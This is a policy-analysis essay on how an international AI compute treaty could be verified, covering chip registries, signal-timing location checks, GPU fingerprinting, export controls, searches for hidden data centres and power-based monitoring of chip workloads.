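The supply chain starts with the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon wafers. Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. TSMC made more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. About 60 processors the size of an H100's fit on one wafer, so a million of them take roughly 17,000 wafers, plus extra to make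 up for defective processors.

Next, TSMC or a specialist company packages each processor with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, and an H100 uses five stacks. Companies such as Super Micro and Dell then build the packaged chips into servers, often eight to a server, and the buyer installs the servers in a data centre.

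Packaging is probably the best point to register chips, because each one is then a finished unit that can carry its own serial number and cryptographic key. Records from earlier steps provide a check on the count. A packager that left 100,000 H100s out of its reports would have to explain what happened to about 1,700 wafers and half a million memory stacks that other companies had recorded.

Chip factories already collect some of this information for the US government. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, set out extra checks for factories and packagers to make on their customers. Factories must also send BIS quarterly reports on some of the companies whose designs they manufacture, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip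 Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

An accurate count of chips does not help track them if the customer's name is false. CSIS reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC presumably knew how many chips it had made, but allegedly did not know who they were for.

### What a registry would record

Tracking becomes much harder after the first sale. Nvidia sells some chips directly to their final users and others through server builders and distributors. The few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world. Under US law, Nvidia and the server builders aren't responsible for what a reseller does unless they knew it meant to divert the chips.

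Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, not how many it still has. One US programme required approved data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The government abolished the programme in November 2026, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

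An international registry would need to record every change of owner or site. One way to keep it accurate would be to hold the seller responsible for each chip until the buyer confirmed its arrival. The seller would then have to account for any chip lost on the way.

A tracking system would also have to account for broken chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a country with a million chips would report about 4,500 dead every year. If those chips still worked, together they could reach MIRI's proposed training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about five days at half their peak speed. Inspectors would therefore have to collect the dead chips or watch their owners destroy them.

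### Chips made in China

A registry based on TSMC's output would miss the chips that China makes for itself. Huawei designs AI chips called Ascend, which Chinese factories make with older lithography machines. Foreign governments can estimate the output from the number of machines in those factories, but the estimate also depends on what share of the chips work, which is a commercial secret. To get an exact count, inspectors would need the same access to Chinese factories and packaging plants as to TSMC's.

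The gap is still small relative to US production. McGuire estimated, as mentioned earlier, that China would produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026. But for every ten million H100-equivalents US firms produce, China would add another 200,000 outside the registry, enough for a very large training run.

The gap may also grow, because China is choosing its own chips even when it could buy better ones. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a more capable successor to the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25 per cent cut, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*. Beijing has avoided the H200 to develop its own industry, NDTV reports, and in November Bessent described "a paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years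 behind. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Any H200s that China bought under licence would have had known serial numbers and named owners, but only China knows about the Ascend chips it makes instead. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued that export controls give the Chinese market to Huawei. Nvidia has an interest in that argument, but a shift to Huawei does make chips harder to count. The problem may spread beyond China, since Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government.

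The United States can slow Chinese chip production by limiting access to the machines that factories need. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and require companies such as ASML to get US permission to service restricted machines already in China. Service visits could also give outsiders some idea of how heavily a factory uses its machines, but if engineers began reporting what they saw, China would have a good reason to keep them out.

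### Timing a signal

Once a chip is running, its owner can prove roughly where it is by answering a signal quickly. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its built-in key and sends it back, and the server measures the time taken. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

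A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of that server. It therefore can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore.

A slow answer proves much less, because it might come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the survey, explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that the method lets officials "rule out that the chip is further away" than it should be. An owner can hide a chip's location by deliberately slowing its answers, but the chip will then fail the test.

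Someone could pass the test from the wrong place only by speeding up the answers. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre and other fast connections could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This would mainly work against a server that judged distance by normal internet delays, which are well above the physical minimum. Assuming the fastest possible signal would make the server harder to fool. Even radio signals, which travel about 300 km per millisecond, could cover at most 1,500 km and back in 10 milliseconds, well short of the distance from Singapore to China.

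The method is harder to use near a border. Hanoi is about 130 km from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a local server within 1.3 milliseconds, including the time it needs to sign the number. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmark servers near countries where diversion is likely. Someone would also have to protect the servers, because an attacker who controlled one could report false times.

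The system would be cheap. The survey gives estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The higher annual figure would buy about 400 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. Developers have already built a basic version for the H100. But the method works only when a chip is running and connected to a network, so it can't detect diversion from a ship or a warehouse.

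Nvidia developed Fleet Intelligence as optional software for data-centre operators. Its location feature uses communication delays with Nvidia's servers to estimate which country a chip is in, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI to use the software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips.

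TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't said when foreign neoclouds will have to use the tool or exactly how audits will establish where the chips are. The tool runs on the H100's generation of chips, but only the two newer generations support its cryptographic proof of identity.

### Knowing which chip answered

A fast answer is useful only if it comes from the right chip. If someone extracted a chip's secret key, they could move the chip elsewhere and leave a decoy in Singapore to answer the signals. Tee and Happel (2026) explain in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia's security features aren't designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone who physically has the chip. A government with a good laboratory might well succeed in extracting the key.

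They suggest identifying each GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes) by tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can copy to another chip. Their program makes the processing units inside a chip race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter differs slightly from chip to chip, and the record of these races serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed changes the conditions of the race, so an owner can't reuse an old fingerprint. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it, and the landmark server would later request one of them.

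Tee and Happel tested this on 24 H200s that they rented through a cloud service. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, making 480 runs. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the manufacturer's record and tried to match the other two to it:

| Test | Correct matches | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

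In another test, with 8 chips and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

These are good results for a first attempt, but a registry would need much lower error rates. The confidence interval for the two-run test includes error rates of up to 1.5 per cent, which would mean 1,500 false alarms each time a server checked 100,000 chips. Picking out one chip among 100,000 is also harder than among 24. Tee and Happel haven't yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same when a chip ages, changes temperature or is moved to another site.

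Timing may be a bigger problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, nearly 300 times as long as the 10-millisecond round trip in the Singapore example. An owner who made the program run 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel an extra 2,900 km each way. Tee and Happel recognise that a faster program or an overclocked chip could undermine the method. Separate checks might avoid this, with quick signed answers to show location and occasional fingerprints to show identity, but a decoy with a stolen key could then pass the location test while the real chip supplied the fingerprint from abroad.

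### Checks that could start within a year

Avellar and Grunewald reviewed ten methods that the United States could introduce in about a year to enforce its export controls. Six of them check where chips are:

| Method | Readiness | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
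| Fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to return a chip | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Timing a signal | Novel | High | Not invasive |

The other four check who the buyers are and what they do with the chips, and none rates higher than medium.

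BIS would spot-check chips by picking a serial number at random and giving the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If 1 per cent of a company's chips were missing, 300 requests would have about a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one missing chip. The deadline might leave time to bring back a smuggled chip, since a flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier, which makes it harder to send the chip from the wrong country.

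On-site inspection can fail too. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accuse three men linked to Super Micro of using non-working replica servers to deceive inspectors. Inspectors can guard against this by switching on a sample of the machines and verifying the chips' identities. BIS would also struggle to inspect many sites. The administration has requested $450 million for it for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think this wouldn't fully close its resource gap, so they want accredited private auditors to do much of the work.

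The two researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, and nobody has tested the methods against a determined opponent. The researchers considered companies that smuggle chips and buyers with links to a state. Under an agreement, the state itself might cheat, and it could control the building, the network and the courier. If the chip's key is secure, timing a signal would be harder for a state to defeat than most of the other methods, because no signal can travel faster than light.

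### What export controls have shown

The best test of chip tracking so far is the US attempt to keep advanced chips out of China, and the results are poor. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, cites an estimate that about 140,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, providing roughly 10 per cent of the country's training capacity and 6 per cent of its inference capacity. Higher estimates put the shares at 40 and 30 per cent. The estimates differ by a factor of four or more because there is no reliable registry of chips.

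Individual cases can also be large. Reuters linked a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, to at least $7.5 billion of shipments of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and says it obeys export laws. Nvidia said in October that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with China's existing capacity, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

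A treaty with a low compute cap can tolerate far fewer untracked chips than export controls can. At half their peak speed, 140,000 H100s working together could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about four hours, and 1,000 could reach it in just over three weeks.

### Rented chips

Knowing a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. In the mid-2020s, Chinese companies couldn't buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chips in those countries could have passed a location check while training a model for a company in Beijing.

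On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule to stop this, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another restricted country access to computing power above a set limit. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure for chips, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same limit applies to a group of linked data centres.

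The rule also covers chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre may need permission if it later starts renting that much capacity to a restricted customer. If the data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence. US-based companies are exempt, but Katten notes that they must report monthly.

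The threshold suits a policy of slowing a rival but would be far too high for MIRI's treaty. At half their peak speed, 750 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. A company could also rent just under the limit from several unlinked data centres. The rule may help an agreement most through the records it forces suppliers and data centres to keep. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has also said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. These disclosures would start a national registry in a country that belongs to neither side.

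### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. According to Eastland, congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose approval was needed had agreed by 4 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The AI Overwatch Act would impose a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

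The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of exported AI chips or monitor the inventory, which leaves the department a lot of discretion. A July 2025 version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed on-site audits, certificates from US companies and signal timing as alternatives. If the department accepted certificates, it would mostly rely on the companies' word.

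In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account. Less than three weeks later, the company made its own tracking tool compulsory for some customers, which makes the claim that tracking is infeasible hard to maintain.

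It is less clear whether tracking would work against a clever opponent. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the methods are brittle and that nobody has tested them at scale. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that someone could fake the location of chips tracked only by software, but argues that this would be difficult for a data centre with many thousands of them. That reply is reasonable for export controls but less reassuring for MIRI's draft, which requires registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

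### Controls by one side and accounting by both

The Chip Security Act applies to chips that leave the United States. It wouldn't count the chips in American data centres, the largest stock in the world, or give China any information about them. An agreement between the United States and China would have to cover both countries' chips, wherever they were made, and let each side check the other's figures.

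China is also writing export controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. They would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps. ChinaTalk reported that exporters have to register in advance until the final list takes effect. Like the US rules, these controls apply to what leaves the country and wouldn't reveal how many chips China has at home.

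Avellar and Grunewald argue that enforcing export controls is a chance to test methods that a later agreement could use. They are probably right on the technical side. An international inspectorate would benefit from landmark servers, auditors who can recognise a fake server, and several years of data on false alarms, all of which would take a long time to develop from nothing.

The politics are less encouraging. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as a backdoor into secure systems, which the company denies, according to TRT World. The American bill tries to answer part of this concern. It may not be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, as Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out. But Foster plans a stricter bill next year under which advanced chips would have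 to verify a licence before going online, so Beijing has some reason to think that tracking may lead to control. (A later section covers controls of that kind.)

Export controls also give owners a reason to hide chips. A Chinese company that declared a smuggled H100 to an international registry would be admitting that it got round US law, and might expose its supplier to prosecution. The US and Chinese governments would probably have to promise not to punish anyone for chips declared by a certain date. An amnesty would be unpopular in Congress, but without one the first declaration would leave out smuggled chips, and inspectors would start without knowing who held a large number of them.

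Fudan University's Jiang told NDTV that China would like the United States to remove "containment measures" such as export controls if it wants cooperation on AI. The United States could make a narrower offer to license more chips for declared facilities in China, provided that jointly controlled landmark servers confirmed the chips' locations, and to accept the same checks on its own data centres. China might still refuse, since it has shown little interest in the H200. The offer would be more attractive to China if it covered newer chips, but the AI Overwatch Act would forbid that for at least 18 months.

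## Whether undeclared data centres could be found

A registry works best for chips tracked from the factory onwards, but companies sold millions of AI chips before any registry existed. A government that wanted to break an agreement could leave some of these chips out of its declaration and run them in a secret data centre, which the other side would then have to find.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider finding undeclared data centres the weakest part of enforcement. They divide enforcement into three tasks: getting every new chip into a monitored facility, finding chips outside those facilities, and preventing forbidden work on the chips inside. As a crude last resort, governments could halt production at the few factories that make new chips. Inspectors who can't tell what a monitored chip is doing can cut its power. Neither option helps with a data centre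 that nobody has found. Both researchers have helped write proposals for international limits on AI, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

Searching for undeclared data centres matters most when an agreement starts, because the number of hidden chips can't grow if every chip made after that date goes to a monitored facility. But the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared contain more measures for supervising known chips than for finding hidden ones.

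### How many chips are unaccounted for

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, looks for large data centres in satellite images, building permits and company documents. It had located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 3 million, when Koopmanschap and Barten used its data. It had traced many more chips to an owner:

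| Owner | Chips |
|---|---|
| Named company | 15.7 million |
| Somebody in China | 1.12 million |
| Others, including smaller companies and unknown buyers | 3.36 million |

Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so the other 85 per cent isn't necessarily being hidden. Most chips belong to companies that a government could ask about them. Five US companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

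The figure of one million is a judgement rather than a count, and it may be too low for China, the country American negotiators would worry about most. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total. The institute's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

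The ownership figures probably list some of those chips under their first buyer, so even a chip with a known owner may be somewhere else. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation in the United States, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The records do not show where the other 50,000 or so are.

The search for large sites has made progress. By November 2026 Epoch AI had listed 96 AI data centres, and the five with the most computing power together held about 4.4 million H100-equivalents. But nobody was trying to hide these sites, and some cover several buildings and use as much electricity as a city. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses obscure sites below 100 megawatts (MW), which together could hold significant computing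 power.

### What satellites and electricity records can show

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat and needs equipment outside to get rid of it. That equipment is usually the best clue in a satellite image. An H100 and the machinery around it draw about one kilowatt, so 10,000 of them need about 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling equipment at three sizes of site:

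| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | Ordinary commercial buildings |

The largest of these sites would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

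The only test supporting the 10 MW figure is of a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 for recognising data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The misses show that this classifier has trouble with small sites, but the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test can't establish the size at which detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten add that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

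A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms. If analysts checked a million buildings and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the ordinary ones, they would have about 10,000 buildings to investigate.

Electricity records are another clue, because AI chips often run day and night while most commercial buildings use much less power after hours. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 ordinary data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A hidden 0.1 MW site would also resemble many cold stores and other businesses that use power around the clock.

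The methods differ in the access they need. Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, but aircraft need access to its airspace and analysts need electricity records from its utilities. Sensors that detect vibration from cooling machinery have to be near the building, so they can help confirm a suspected site but can't be used to search a whole country. Electricity records complement satellite images because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power.

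All of this assumes the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to hide. They stress that this range is very uncertain. It is probably the estimate that matters most for a treaty, because a government that cheats will presumably try to hide its data centres.

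### What a hidden site could do

The danger from a hidden site depends on the limit that its owner wants to break. At half their peak speed, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days. The same calculation for other sites and limits gives:

| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 23 days | 230 days |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 23 days | 230 days | 6 years |
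| 1,000 | 23 days | 230 days | 6 years | 63 years |
| 100 | 230 days | 6 years | 63 years | 630 years |

With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a site too small for Clymer's classifier would need most of a year or longer to exceed the limit. With MIRI's limit of 10^24, a site that looks like a supermarket from above could exceed it in 23 days, and a single container could in 230. Under a stricter limit, inspectors would therefore have to look for much smaller sites among many more ordinary buildings.

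But breaching a strict cap is also less dangerous. Dozens of models already exceed MIRI's limit, so a secret run that barely exceeded it might produce nothing new. A cheater would still need a large site, a long time or better algorithms to go well beyond existing models. Inspectors could therefore miss some small breaches without disaster, as long as they caught the big ones.

A looser cap doesn't remove the problem either, because a state that managed to hide 100,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks.

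### Witnesses, records and spies

People who work in an undeclared data centre could reveal it even if satellites miss it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, and note that these have strong precedents. They can also reveal what photographs can't show, such as the purpose of a training run. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowers could remain useful even if a developer split its chips between small sites. Baker and colleagues also suggest asking suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment, whose records could reveal a customer that had bought its chips secretly.

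A hidden site is easier to keep secret when fewer people know about it. If each of them had a 1 per cent chance each year of telling an outsider, a project known to 200 people would have an 87 per cent chance of exposure within a year, while one known to ten would have about a 10 per cent chance. The real odds might be much lower, because a government would choose loyal staff and could threaten their families. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose the 100,000-chip site that satellites might miss than a container with 100 chips.

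Smuggling cases show what investigators can learn from sales records and informants. Epoch AI has collected public allegations that chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025, although courts haven't yet ruled on most of these allegations. In one case, a broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia. Epoch AI guesses that the known cases account for about a quarter of all diversion, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

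Many cases also come to light long after the chips have moved. A prosecutor can accept this delay, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. Late detection is much less useful under a treaty if the chips can finish a forbidden training run in a few weeks.

Some evidence from China has been easy to get. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that Bloomberg found the plans in permit documents, where the operators named the restricted chips they intended to use. But the operators had little reason to hide this, since Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of chips that are under US export controls. If Beijing had signed a treaty and decided to cheat, it would be unlikely to let such details appear in permits.

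Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much they could add. Public estimates of China's chip stock vary so much that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for the US government to monitor cloud companies more closely, while hoping that it already has a credible estimate in secret. Agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants, which public researchers can't. Yet a treaty needs evidence that one government can show to another, and an agency may prefer to keep quiet about a hidden site rather than expose its source. (A later section discusses short-notice inspections, which could test such suspicions.)

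### Collecting the chips first

Governments could do most of the searching before an agreement takes effect. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies supply them and several sites can work together as one data centre. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites, compare the total with sales records and ask about any difference.

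Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, relies on this approach. The United States and China trace existing chips through customer records, move them into data centres that both can audit, and then set a joint limit on AI capabilities that rises over time. The project estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the scenario. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, give a similar figure of about 99 per cent for the share of relevant computing power in large data centres that countries could declare.

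These figures are far above the 15 per cent that Epoch AI had located, because Epoch AI worked from public sources, whereas Plan A assumes that two determined governments would give investigators access to their companies' records. It is less clear whether 98.5 per cent is realistic for China. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so investigators could miss no more than about 30,000. Even if they found every legal chip, they would have to find more than 95 per cent of the 660,000 smuggled ones, which have the worst records.

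Even 30,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than a day and 10^26 in 77 days. Plan A accepts a hidden stock of about that share because the monitored projects would have nearly all the other chips and would keep advancing. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the plan aims to solve the main safety problems within a decade or two. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team had differing intuitions about secret projects and remains substantially uncertain.

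The calculation is less reassuring for MIRI's halt, because the most capable legal AI wouldn't improve and a secret project wouldn't have to progress faster than legal developers to overtake them. Inspectors also couldn't wait for hidden chips to break. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year mentioned in the previous section, a hidden stock would lose less than 5 per cent of its chips in ten years, though old chips may fail faster.

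Starting to track chips before the limits take effect would help more. If the world's stock tripled between the start of tracking and the start of the limits, only a third of it would have an uncertain history. Early tracking also requires less trust than a cap, because neither side has to stop anything during the count.

### Better algorithms and scattered sites

Smaller sites will become a concern as developers learn to train models with less compute. At the threefold annual improvement mentioned earlier, a model that now takes 23 days to train on 100,000 chips could be trained in the same time on about 11,000 chips after two years and about 1,200 after four. Over those four years, the smallest site of concern would shrink from a large industrial complex to a building with the same cooling equipment as a hotel.

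Restrictions on research could delay this. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes that software would still improve by 50 per cent a year under MIRI's treaty. At that rate, the compute needed would take nearly six years to fall tenfold, instead of about two. The 50 per cent figure came from correspondence with the treaty's drafters rather than from measurement. As discussed earlier, nobody knows how well a ban on research would work.

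Developers can also divide a training run between sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which a developer links several clusters, from decentralised training, in which many volunteers contribute their own machines. Both make a run harder to detect and shut down, because no single building has to be large.

The largest published run with the low-communication methods that Rahman studied used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's ceiling, to train Covenant-72B, a model with about 72 billion parameters. Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate how far these methods could scale. The results suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold with clusters that are each too small to require registration. This is a serious problem for MIRI's sixteen-chip limit.

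The result is better supported for low caps than for high ones. Rahman fitted the main assumptions to experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training in parallel, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. The simulator also assumes that the developer has plenty of fresh training data and is willing to train for up to two years. But Covenant-72B did better than some of the simulator's original assumptions, and researchers are still improving the methods.

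Splitting a training run across more sites wastes more of the chips' work, and at the largest scales the resulting model is only as good as one from an ordinary run with a fraction of the compute. A cheater who scatters a project therefore needs more chips as well as more locations, and a long run gives informants and inspectors more time to find the project.

For these reasons Rahman favours chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections over attempts to spot the training from outside. The registration rule would cover a cluster's memory as well as its speed, since memory limits the size of model that a small site can train. But Koopmanschap and Barten left consumer graphics cards out of their analysis. A registry that also left them out would have a gap that grows as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

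## Whether the use of chips can be checked without exposing secrets

An inspector in a declared data centre can count the chips but can't see what they are doing. Records of the work would show this, but they might contain a company's model weights, its customers' conversations or details of a military project, and no government would hand those to a rival. The inspector can't rely on the owner's reports either, because the owner controls the software that produces them. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so neither side can be sure that the other's chips have no hidden functions.

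A good check must show that the declared work took place and that the chips did nothing else. Ruling out other work is harder, because a data centre might serve every customer it declared and still train a banned model at night, when demand is low.

### Inspectors, seals and cameras

Inspections could start almost at once. MIRI suggests that inspectors count the chips, examine them for tampering, audit security and install cameras. They could also put seals on server racks to show whether anyone has opened them.

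Arms control offers a precedent. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah. Neither side had to reveal how it built its missiles, because they were so large that inspectors could check for them at the gate. Someone can send a trained model over a cable or carry it out on a pocket-sized drive, so inspectors of data centres need instruments in addition to checks at the gate.

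People also remember what they see. Lawfare, a US national security publication, argues that computer code can protect secrets better than people can, because both sides can read every line and confirm that it passes on only the agreed result.

Guards would still have to protect the instruments. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes continuously monitoring the perimeter, everyone who enters and every device they touch. Sensors would check for radio or sound signals that might carry data out. The owner could insist on inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another.

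### Power meters

An inspector can measure a chip's power use without going through the owner's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. They made five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 language models and did 25 kinds of non-AI work.

During training, a chip's power use dips briefly each time it updates the weights, which creates a recognisable pattern. Inference doesn't update the weights, so it lacks these dips. The researchers' program distinguished between training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it.

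The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The program caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time, even when it had learned only from the other disguises. It caught the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and at least 98 per cent of the time after the researchers added a rule for detecting the dip. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a cheater would lose time even if the disguise worked.

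*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that chips already take, and collecting them adds no overhead. Gargiulo and Kulp report that the method averaged 98 per cent accuracy across 20 ways of disguising training, but only 43 per cent on the hardest. The chip owner's software reports the readings, so it could replay old ones from permitted work.

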